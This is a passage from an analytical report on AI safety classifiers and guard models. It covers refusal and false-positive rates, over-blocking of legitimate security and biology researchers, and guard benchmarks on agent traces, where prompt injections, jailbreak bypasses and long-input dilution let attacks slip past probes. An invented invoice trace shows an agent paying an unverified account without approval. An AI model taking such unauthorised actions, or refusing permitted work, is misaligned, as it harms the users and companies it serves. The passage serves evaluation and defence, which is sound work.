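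A cascade can also miss the attacks that its probe misses. In the 10,000-token example, the mean probe's score of −0.99 would classify the prompt as harmless with high confidence, so the language model would never receive it. Flash caught 94% of long attacks when it checked every message, but behind a mean probe it would receive few of them. The rolling-window probe largely avoids this problem for long inputs. For other kinds of unfamiliar input, a developer would need to check how many attacks score below τ₁, but the study reports only the cascade's overall error.

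Anthropic uses a similar design to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 from requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on Haiku's. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system used about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier reading every exchange.

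This probe also limits dilution, since it averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and uses a moving average in operation. But Cunningham and colleagues cut their test conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they compared the probe with text classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform on prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

### Error rates on real traffic

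Cunningham and colleagues ran the complete system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025 and found that it would refuse 0.05% of requests. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. Two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer requests, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more compute.

A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If 1,000 of those million requests came from virologists, the system could refuse half of them and still have an overall rate of 0.05%, provided it refused nothing else. Cunningham and colleagues don't break the rate down by kind of input. They did find that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which suggests that false alarms fall disproportionately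 on scientists.

Safeguards can block nearly all questions on one subject and still intervene in few sessions overall, as happened with Claude Fable 5. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the model's safeguards switched users to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

Rates per session and per request aren't comparable either. If a classifier has an independent 0.05% chance of flagging each request, a session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. A figure of "under 5% of sessions" could therefore come from a classifier as lenient as the one on Sonnet 4.5, or from a much stricter one used in shorter sessions.

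In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now get through much more often. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use ones, which have both beneficial and dangerous applications. But the announcement doesn't include a recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier now misses more of these requests.

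After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how large that increase is. The 99% figure is a poor guide to recall on other attacks because Anthropic trained the classifier to catch this one.

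Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours testing the Sonnet 4.5 system without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one method that works across most harmful requests in an area. Anthropic says testers also found none in thousands of hours on Fable 5. In one outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests, but the Gemini study suggests that multi-turn attacks are considerably harder to detect.

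### Results by level of risk

Some developers separate harmful from harmless requests in their results, which makes the two kinds of error visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for biology:

| Type of biology prompt | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe response | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless | No unnecessary refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% |

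Unsafe responses to severe prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. These figures are for the model alone, without OpenAI's separate misuse filter, which could catch some of the remaining unsafe responses but also add false alarms. Each figure combines prompts from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, so readers can't tell from the table whether the model is weak on any one of them.

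SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tests models and their filters together. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes BioTIER, a test with harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. An outside test with fixed prompts makes it easier to compare companies, which otherwise choose their own prompts and definitions of harm.

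None of these figures is broken down by length, language or genre. A low miss rate on severe biology prompts, for example, could come entirely from short English questions. The Gemini study is more informative in this respect, but its error rates come from research test sets and cover only requests, so they aren't error rates for the filters Google deployed.

### Effects on legitimate researchers

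Security professionals noticed the strict filters soon after Fable 5's release. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, saying the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. This is one expert's experience rather than a measured rate, but it is consistent with Anthropic's description of the filter.

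Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic has also published the four categories that the cyber classifier uses:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them | Block |
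| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws in code | Allow, with some false alarms |

These categories make complaints easier to interpret. A professional hired to test a company's security by attacking its systems does legitimate work, but the classifier's rule is to block requests for help with it. More training examples of this work wouldn't help unless Anthropic also changed the rule. But blocking a programmer who is fixing a known flaw is a false positive by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic gives no error rate for any of the four categories, so a security team can't estimate how often each problem will occur.

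After the August update, Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A lower false positive rate on everyday health questions makes little difference to biologists.

OpenAI has measured how much its restrictions affect defensive security work. Its tests compare GPT-6 Astra under standard access with Astra under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for authorised defenders. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 100% of the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Moving from standard access to Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for writing code that demonstrates a vulnerability, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on a system. The model's abilities are presumably the same in both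 settings, so most of the difference probably comes from the restrictions. The breakdown by task makes these figures more useful to a security team than an average over all traffic. But because they measure only whether tasks were completed, they don't separate the model's own refusals, the filter's blocks and ordinary failures.

Access programmes also provide information that the text of a request often lacks. A request to test a bank's defences may have the same wording whether or not the bank has authorised it, and a classifier that sees only the text can't then tell the two apart, however much it is trained. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives life science professionals access to Claude models with less restrictive safeguards. Checking who is asking reduces false alarms for approved users, but it doesn't help students or independent researchers who don't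 qualify, and the developer still has to detect misuse by people who do.

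## Records of AI agents using tools

The classifiers described so far mostly check what people ask an AI model or what it answers. An agent also calls tools that search email, edit files or move money. The record of its run, called a trace, contains the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results. Most published guard models were trained mainly on prompts and answers, so traces differ from most of their training data even when the harm is a familiar one, such as fraud.

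In this invented trace, an agent works for the accounts department of a small company:

| Step | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Asks the agent to prepare this month's supplier invoices for approval on Friday |
| 2 | Agent | Searches the company's email for invoices |
| 3 | Email tool | Returns a $4,800 invoice from a paper supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks |
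| 4 | Agent | Opens the supplier's record in the company's database |
| 5 | Database tool | Returns the record, with the old account number |
| 6 | Agent | Replaces the account number with the one in the email |
| 7 | Agent | Schedules a payment of $4,800 for today |
| 8 | Agent | Tells the user that the invoices are ready |

Each message could come from an ordinary working day, so a classifier that reads them separately has little basis for flagging any of them. Together, though, they result in a $4,800 payment to an unverified account before anyone has approved the invoice. If a fraudster wrote the note about the new bank, the company has probably lost the money.

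### How a trace differs from a chat

Much of a trace is structured text. A tool call consists of a tool's name and a list of arguments, and the only sign of danger may be an account number that doesn't match the one from several steps earlier. Fomin's comparison showed that some guard models can't represent tools in their input.

Tool results come from neither the user nor the agent. They can be wrong or out of date, or contain instructions from an outsider. The classifier has to judge what the agent did with them. An agent that finds a malicious instruction in an email and ignores it has done nothing unsafe, although the trace contains harmful text.

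Harm can also depend on how steps relate to each other. Replacing the account number in step 6 is dangerous because the agent relied on the email from step 3 without checking it. The lies about failed tool calls that MOOD's guards missed also depend on the relation between steps. The right label depends on what the user authorised, too. If the user had confirmed the new account by telephone and asked the agent to pay, steps 6 and 7 would be correct.

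*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested whether guard models take this kind of context into account. It used pairs of traces with identical messages and the same final action, but in the unsafe trace, the description of the tool the agent calls was missing some information. Three guard models gave the unsafe trace the higher score no more often than chance. On pairs that differed in openly harmful content, they did so more than 70% of the time.

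Yet the guards' internal activations contained the distinction. A simple linear readout ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly. When Jiao and Anderson removed the same information from a tool that the agent never called, the readout was close to chance, so it was not just detecting the edit. The guards apparently don't use this information in their final verdicts. But missing tool documentation is a narrow kind of unsafe tool use, and these pairs don't test authorisation.

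### How researchers build and label traces

Researchers have few real traces of agents doing damage, so they mostly generate synthetic ones. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most widely used collections, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. For each trace, software picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and a set of tools. It might combine a corrupted tool result, a failure to check that result and a financial loss. A language model then plans a task around this combination and writes the whole trace, including the tool results, without running any tools.

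The software also builds safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. Some traces contain a delayed risk, where an early step that seems harmless, such as creating a user group, leads to damage several turns later.

The current version has 1,000 traces, 497 of them unsafe. Each trace averages nine turns and about 4,000 tokens. A trace counts as unsafe if the agent does something unsafe at any step, even if its final answer is harmless. Five team members checked the whole collection, with two reviewers for each trace. They changed only five of the safe or unsafe labels, but made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels of risk, failure and harm. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

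The table shows results for some of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested. The false positive rates can be calculated from the other figures they report.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 51.5% | 0.4% | under 1% | 0.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.1% | 3.8% | under 1% | 7.3 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 64.0% | 88.9% | 61% | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4% | 71.0% | 18% | 74.9 |
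| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 87.1% | 40% | 76.7 |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 missed nearly everything, but their instructions may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues used the official templates, which tell both guards to judge only the last message. In the invoice example, that message just says that the invoices are ready, so a guard that passes it has followed its instructions. The results are a reason for caution when running these guards on traces with the default template, but they don't show how well the guards would do if told to judge the whole trace.

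F1 is a poor measure here because almost half of the traces are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every trace would score 66.4. AgentDoG scored 71.1, which is not far above that, and wrongly flagged 61% of the safe traces.

AgentDoG is a guard model from the same laboratory. Its developers trained it on traces from a collection of over 100,000, generated in much the same way as ATBench (*AgentDoG*, 2026). Its accuracy was 92.8% on the first version of ATBench, which had 500 traces and used only tools absent from the training data, and 64.0% on the current version.

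The newer traces are more than twice as long on average, so greater difficulty may explain some of AgentDoG's drop in accuracy. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a general model, also fell, from 90.0% to 69.0%. But GPT-5.2 was one of four models that voted on the labels for the first version, which could have raised its earlier score, and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same on both versions. AgentDoG had therefore probably learned some patterns in the earlier traces that didn't hold in the newer ones, even though both versions came from closely related software.

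The probes Jiao and Anderson trained on activations had a similar problem. They used six collections of traces, including ATBench, and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe traces. With training data from all six, their best design on the Qwen3-4B model averaged 86.2. When they left out each collection in turn, the average fell to 65.7, slightly above AgentDoG's 61.1, and the score on ATBench fell from 94.5 to 58.7.

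### One case in several formats

*UniGuard* tries to make a guard's verdict depend less on format. The researchers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model turn each one into conversations, traces of a single agent and traces of several agents working together. With the original prompts and 496 original answers, this gave 8,482 training examples, 5,986 of them traces.

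The versions of a case may have less in common than this suggests, because the published instructions require the language model to write "one new safety case" with a specified type of failure, without copying the content of the original.

The researchers used these examples to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In ordinary training, the guard learns only to predict each example's label. Contrastive training also rewards it for representing different versions of a case in similar ways. The guard turns each example i into a vector zᵢ of length 1. For another version p of the same case with the same label, the loss is

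loss = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

where the sum covers p and the other examples used for comparison, and τ is a constant, here 0.07. Suppose a prompt about stealing customer data has a similarity zᵢ·zₚ of 0.5 to a trace of the same case and 0.8 to a trace of an unrelated one. The fraction in brackets is then 1.4%, and the loss is 4.3. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, the fraction rises to 81% and the loss falls to 0.2.

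The researchers tested the guard on ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. In PolicyGuardBench, the guard judges whether an agent's trace breaks a written policy. DynaBench, from DynaGuard's developers, uses the same task with other interactions. The table shows F1 scores.

| Classifier | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (base model) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
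| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

UniGuard scored 56.57 points higher than its base model on ATBench, 60.52 higher on PolicyGuardBench and 18.26 higher on DynaBench. AgentDoG, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other guard models on their own developers' benchmark, but PolicyGuard scored only 7.1 on ATBench. UniGuard was more consistent across the three benchmarks, although it came first on none of them.

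Most of the gain comes from the new training examples rather than the contrastive method. Trained on the same examples with labels alone, the same guard scored 46.7, 55.0 and 65.5, achieving about 71% of the average gain. Adding contrastive training raised the scores by another 19.3, 11.8 and 9.3 points. Larger base models hardly helped, since versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored within about a point of the small one.

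The gain on ATBench is also weaker evidence of generalisation than its size suggests. UniGuard trained on thousands of traces, so only the way ATBench lays out tool calls and results was new. The 14 types of failure that the researchers used to generate traces match ATBench's 14 one for one. Removing the single-agent traces from training lowered the ATBench score only to 62.4, but the multi-agent traces remained. The researchers did not remove both kinds, so the results don't show whether training on prompts, answers and conversations alone carries over to traces.

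A classifier that flagged every trace in ATBench would also score 66.4, the same as UniGuard. *UniGuard* doesn't report recall or a false positive rate for ATBench, so readers can't tell how well the guard separates safe traces from unsafe ones. The results on the other two benchmarks are better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar inputs, because those benchmarks use a kind of written policy that was absent from its training data.

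### Confidence and human review

A deployer can let a guard decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. This works only if the guard's confidence is a good indication of how often it is right. Expected calibration error measures the gap. The tester groups verdicts by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where group b contains n_b of the N verdicts. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and 20 with 70% confidence, and 60% of the verdicts in each group are right. The gaps are 35 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30 points.

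Every public guard model in the comparison had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of the three new benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard's error was between 2 and 9 points on ordinary prompts and answers, but between 39.5 and 49.2 points on the new benchmarks. A deployer who checked calibration only on chat would trust the guard's confidence scores on traces far too much. If the guard gives the invoice trace a 95% probability of being safe, a human reviewer probably won't look at it.

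To reduce calibration error, UniGuard compares the guard's confidence in each example with the average probability that it gives the right label on other versions of the same case. Training penalises large differences, and penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. This lowered the error from 26.4 to 7.9 points on ATBench, from 38.1 to 10.0 on PolicyGuardBench and from 25.4 to 5.9 on DynaBench. Thermometer, an existing method that learns how much to adjust a model's confidence, did almost as well, with errors of 9.1, 12.6 and 9.0 points.

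The researchers also simulated human review. They set a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases alone and send the rest to people, then applied it to ATBench. The guard decided only 34.1% of the traces alone without the calibration penalty and 73.3% with it, but its F1 on those traces fell from 87.5 to 75.0. Calibration made the reviewers' workload more predictable, but it isn't clear that it made the guard better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. Comparing the two versions with the same number of cases sent to review would help to answer that.

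A low calibration error doesn't make a guard useful. A guard that labelled every ATBench trace "unsafe" with 50% confidence would have a calibration error close to zero, because it would be right about half the time.

### Checking each step before it runs

A verdict on a finished trace comes too late to stop a payment. A guard that checks each step before it runs can prevent the damage, but its false alarms add up over a run, as they do over a long session of requests. If it wrongly flags a share p of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of n steps is

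1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors were independent, a guard that wrongly flags 2% of steps would wrongly flag about 33% of 20-step runs at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰). Keeping the rate for whole runs at 2% would require a per-step rate of about 0.1%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one unusual tool may trigger the guard at every step of the same run. The rate for whole runs could then be much lower than 33%, so deployers need to measure it on whole runs.

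*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 7,188 single steps from three existing agent benchmarks. For each step, the guard receives the user's request, the earlier steps and the agent's proposed tool call. In AgentHarm, the danger comes from the user's request. ASB includes prompt injections and harmful tools, while AgentDojo has prompt injections that misuse ordinary tools. The table gives recall, followed by a false positive rate calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

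| Classifier | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81%, FPR 18% | 15%, FPR 8% | 22%, FPR 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85%, FPR 31% | 8%, FPR 3% | 2%, FPR 1% |
| GPT-4o | 96%, FPR 78% | 60%, FPR 29% | 100%, FPR 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97%, FPR 46% | 94%, FPR 4% | 89%, FPR 7% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard caught most of the unsafe steps when the user had asked for something harmful, but missed most of them when the request was harmless and the danger came from a tool or its output. They were probably flagging steps because of the harmful request, which resembles their training data, rather than because of the agent's action. The injections in ASB and AgentDojo are deliberate attacks, so both combine an unfamiliar format with evasion.

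GPT-4o caught every unsafe step in AgentDojo but also flagged 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained to judge single steps, did much better, though its training data included other parts of ASB. With its 7% false positive rate on AgentDojo, TS-Guard would still interrupt about half of all harmless ten-step runs if the errors were independent.

How much these interruptions reduce the legitimate work an agent completes depends on how the system responds to a flag. In one test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, the agent completed 21% of its legitimate tasks when the system stopped the run every time TS-Guard flagged something. It completed 43% when the system instead passed it TS-Guard's explanation and let it continue. Injected attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both cases.

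A guard that classifies whole traces accurately may be less accurate on single steps. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tested the same guards on both. AgentDoG, which was trained on whole traces, averaged 74.1% accuracy on three sets of traces but 52.5% on two sets of single steps. TS-Guard averaged 84.0% on steps but 71.5% on traces, with only 56.6% on ATBench. Their own guard, StepGuard, was trained on both and averaged 84.8% on steps and 83.0% on traces. However, they generated its training traces from ATBench's types of risk, so its 71.2% on ATBench doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar risks.

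StepGuard's training data also makes two shortcuts less useful. For each unsafe trace, Zheng and colleagues generate two safe ones with the same beginning, so the guard can't infer the label from the earlier steps. In the invoice example, all three would be identical up to step 5. The agent would then replace the account number in the unsafe trace, refuse to do so in one safe trace, and ask the user to confirm the new details in the other. A fourth trace uses the same tools for a harmless task, to keep the guard from treating a payment tool as a sign of danger in itself.

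### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a guard model can check that text too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,000 examples in English and Chinese, each with a prompt, a model's reasoning and its final answer, and tested 18 guard models on each part. The table shows some of the F1 scores, along with a calculated score for a guard that flags everything.

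| Classifier | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Flagging everything | about 73 | 63 | 62 |

Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts and worst on reasoning. Part of the drop from prompts to reasoning arises because F1 depends on the share of unsafe texts, which is 57% for prompts and 46% for reasoning. Answers are a fairer comparison for reasoning, since 45% of them are unsafe. WildGuard scored ten points lower on reasoning than on answers, and Qwen3Guard eight points lower.

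Some of the remaining gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as unsafe. In one published example, the reasoning describes ways to hide a banned item from airport security, and the answer then refuses to help. Wu and colleagues label the reasoning unsafe, but a guard trained on answers has mostly learned to pass text that leads to a refusal. Three language models chose the labels by majority vote, and people reviewed a label only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support it.

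The reasoning in this test comes from chat models without tools, and many of the prompts are deliberate attacks, so the scores may not predict how well guards would classify an agent's reasoning about an ordinary task. A deployer can also leave the reasoning out, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's check. The classifier then doesn't have to process an unfamiliar kind of text, but it loses any evidence the reasoning contains of what the agent intended.

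### Synthetic traces

The traces in ATBench and in the training data for AgentDoG, UniGuard and StepGuard are synthetic. Language models wrote both the agents' actions and the tool results. The steps in *ToolSafe* come from actual model runs, but in test environments built for research.

There is some evidence that synthetic traces are realistic enough to be useful. Three graduate students gave samples from ATBench an average realism rating of 4.1 out of 5. Li and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 newly generated traces. This raised its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark they describe as real agent records, from 81.0% to 87.6%.

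But these collections leave a lot untested. ATBench is entirely in English, and its traces average nine turns, which is short for an agent that works on a codebase for hours. The traces cover only risks that its designers listed in advance. Many of the safe ones show an agent meeting a danger and avoiding it, while ordinary work contains far more uneventful runs. AgentDoG's 61% false positive rate may therefore greatly overstate how often it would interrupt a typical user. Tests on real traffic, such as Anthropic's test of Claude Code's check, avoid this problem but contain few dangerous actions.

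Authorisation is especially hard to test with synthetic traces. A generated trace usually contains everything needed to judge it, such as a request to prepare invoices but not pay them. In a real company, a manager may have approved the payment in a meeting, or a rule in another system may forbid it. None of these benchmarks measures how often information missing from the trace leads to a wrong verdict.

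## Finding and measuring blind spots before release

Public benchmarks rarely match the inputs of a particular product, so a company that deploys a safety classifier needs its own test. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in Singapore with 17 applications from ten industries, including banking. The teams rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test content safety in applications for outside users. Most safety classifiers are used mainly for content safety, and the earlier cases show that a general benchmark can be a very poor predictor of how well they perform at it.

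The rest of this section uses an invented example. A bank in Miami is preparing an assistant that works in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. It answers customers' questions, reads the documents they upload, and uses tools to look up transactions and schedule transfers. A guard model from another company checks the requests, the answers and the tool calls.

The bank first has to decide what the guard should catch. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends defining this precisely before choosing test items, and stating what the test leaves out. The bank decides the guard should flag requests for help with fraud, scams or money laundering, and any tool call the customer has not authorised. It leaves poor investment advice out of the test because another system handles it.

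### Listing the inputs

The bank uses call-centre records and the designs of the assistant's tools to list the genres, formats, languages and professional fields it expects. Because some genres come in only one format (contracts, for example, are always long documents), the list reduces to four types of input: short questions, pasted emails, long documents and traces. Each can occur in three languages and three fields (everyday banking, mortgages and business finance), which makes 36 combinations.

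Staff then mark which combinations the guard's training data covers. The developer's documentation describes English and Spanish chat and some English traces, but no Creole. If the documentation doesn't mention a combination, they treat it as unfamiliar. They still test the familiar combinations, because they need a score on English emails to interpret a low score on Creole ones.

A full test of all 36 combinations, with 200 harmful cases in each, would take 7,200 cases. The bank instead screens each combination with 20. The results differ little between the three fields, so it mixes the fields and runs the full test on the 12 combinations of input type and language. It keeps each case tagged by field in case a problem with jargon appears later.

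### Writing harmful cases and harmless twins

Each harmful case has a harmless twin with the same language, format, length and vocabulary. For example, a customer in one harmful case wants to invent income on a loan application without the bank noticing, while a customer in the twin asks how the bank checks the income on a loan application. A guard that flags both is probably reacting to the topic. For traces, the two versions differ only in the last step, where the agent schedules either the transfer the customer requested or one that nobody requested.

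Native speakers write the Spanish and Creole cases from scratch, because translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, as happened in MultiJail. The bank keeps all the cases private. NAAIMES recommends this to reduce the risk that a later model trains on the test.

Some traces can't be judged from their text, because the customer's approval is recorded elsewhere. The bank groups these cases separately, since fixing a miss there requires giving the guard more information rather than more training.

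### Labelling and agreement

Two fraud investigators who speak the language label each case independently, without seeing the guard's verdict or the writer's intended label. The bank measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 90% of the cases and each labels half of them harmful. Chance agreement is then 50%, and κ is 0.8. If each labelled only 5% harmful, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and even 92% agreement would give a κ of only 0.16. A high percentage of agreement is therefore weak evidence when one label is rare.

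Wrong labels also distort the measured recall. If 10% of the "harmful" cases are really harmless, a guard with a true recall of 95% and an FPR of 2% will appear to catch

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 86%

A third investigator settles the disagreements. If many of them concern the same question, such as whether advice on legal tax avoidance counts as harmful, the bank needs a clearer rule before it can test the guard.

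Buying or downloading labelled data doesn't avoid this work, because public datasets follow conflicting labelling rules. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine datasets. Some of the datasets used different names for similar harms, and others had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so the researchers merged the categories into 15 and relabelled every sample.

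Three language models from different companies labelled each sample. All three agreed on both the safety verdict and the categories for 20,133 samples, or 62%. Human annotators settled the other 12,327. Many of these disagreements may have been about categories rather than safety, since 35% of the unsafe samples belong to more than one category.

The annotators, from a professional team with a core of 20 to 30 people, passed an exam before starting. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations and checked random samples every day, but they don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another. They call the benchmark human-annotated, although models alone chose 62% of the labels, so any mistake that all three models shared probably remains in the benchmark. A bank that uses language models to label its own cases should have people check a random sample of the unanimous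 labels too.

GuardZoo's datasets are labelled consistently, so guards can be tested on new sources without changing the labelling rule. The researchers fine-tuned several guards on seven of its nine datasets and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. Their own system, RouteGuard, combines a router with specialised guards.

| Guard, after fine-tuning | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new |
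|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| RouteGuard 8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 89.2% | 87.1% |

F1 fell partly because a smaller share of the new samples is unsafe. The published figures imply that at least 57% of the familiar test samples are unsafe, compared with at most 24% of the new ones. But Qwen3Guard's recall also fell sharply. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught at least 84% of the unsafe samples from familiar sources and at most 35% of those from new ones. Conflicting labels are unlikely to explain this drop, because the researchers relabelled both groups in the same way.

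### Fixing the threshold and reporting each combination

Before the test, the bank sets the guard's threshold at the score that flags 1% of ordinary harmless messages in English and Spanish. With 1,000 messages, this means ten flags, and the true rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%, so the bank uses 10,000. It then keeps the threshold fixed, because choosing the best threshold for each combination from the test results would make the guard look better than it will be in use.

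The table shows the results for 200 harmful cases and 200 twins in each combination.

| Input | English | Spanish | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 96%, FPR 3% | 95%, FPR 4% | 92%, FPR 5% |
| Pasted emails | 94%, FPR 4% | 93%, FPR 4% | 89%, FPR 20% |
| Long documents | 92%, FPR 4% | 91%, FPR 5% | 87%, FPR 6% |
| Traces | 90%, FPR 5% | 89%, FPR 6% | 46%, FPR 2% |

The guard misses more than half of the harmful Creole traces, yet its recall over all 2,400 harmful cases is 88%. Averages by language or format also understate the problem, since recall is 79% for Creole and 75% for traces.

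Weighting the results by expected traffic almost completely hides the low recall on Creole traces. Suppose 5% of the bank's inputs are in Creole and 6% of those are traces, so Creole traces make up 0.3% of the total. If English and short questions dominate the rest, overall recall is about 95%. Improving recall on Creole traces from 46% to 90% would raise overall recall by only 0.1 points. But traces are where the assistant can move money, and criminals may learn which route works and use it more.

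The bank could not have predicted this result from the other combinations. In English, recall is six points lower on traces than on short questions. On short questions, recall is four points lower in Creole than in English. If the two differences simply added together, recall on Creole traces would be about 86%.

### How many cases are enough

If a guard catches 70 of 100 harmful cases, its recall on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. This is the 95% confidence interval from Wilson's formula:

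[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. The next table shows how the interval narrows as n grows.

| Harmful cases | Interval if the guard catches 70% | Interval if it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48–85% | 70–97% |
| 50 | 56–81% | 79–96% |
| 100 | 60–78% | 83–94% |
| 200 | 63–76% | 85–93% |
| 1,000 | 67–73% | 88–92% |

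The size of each group matters, not the size of the whole test. GuardZoo has 32,460 samples, but only 70 have child abuse as their sole category.

Comparing two groups takes more cases than measuring one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 90% from 80% takes 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196 cases per group, which is why the bank wrote 200. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 680, but telling 90% from 50% takes only about 17, so a screen with 20 cases per combination can find the worst blind spots.

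The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool called optstop that applies a similar idea to AI evaluations. It keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. A tester who does this by hand should write down the stopping rule before starting, because stopping as soon as a result looks good biases the estimate upwards.

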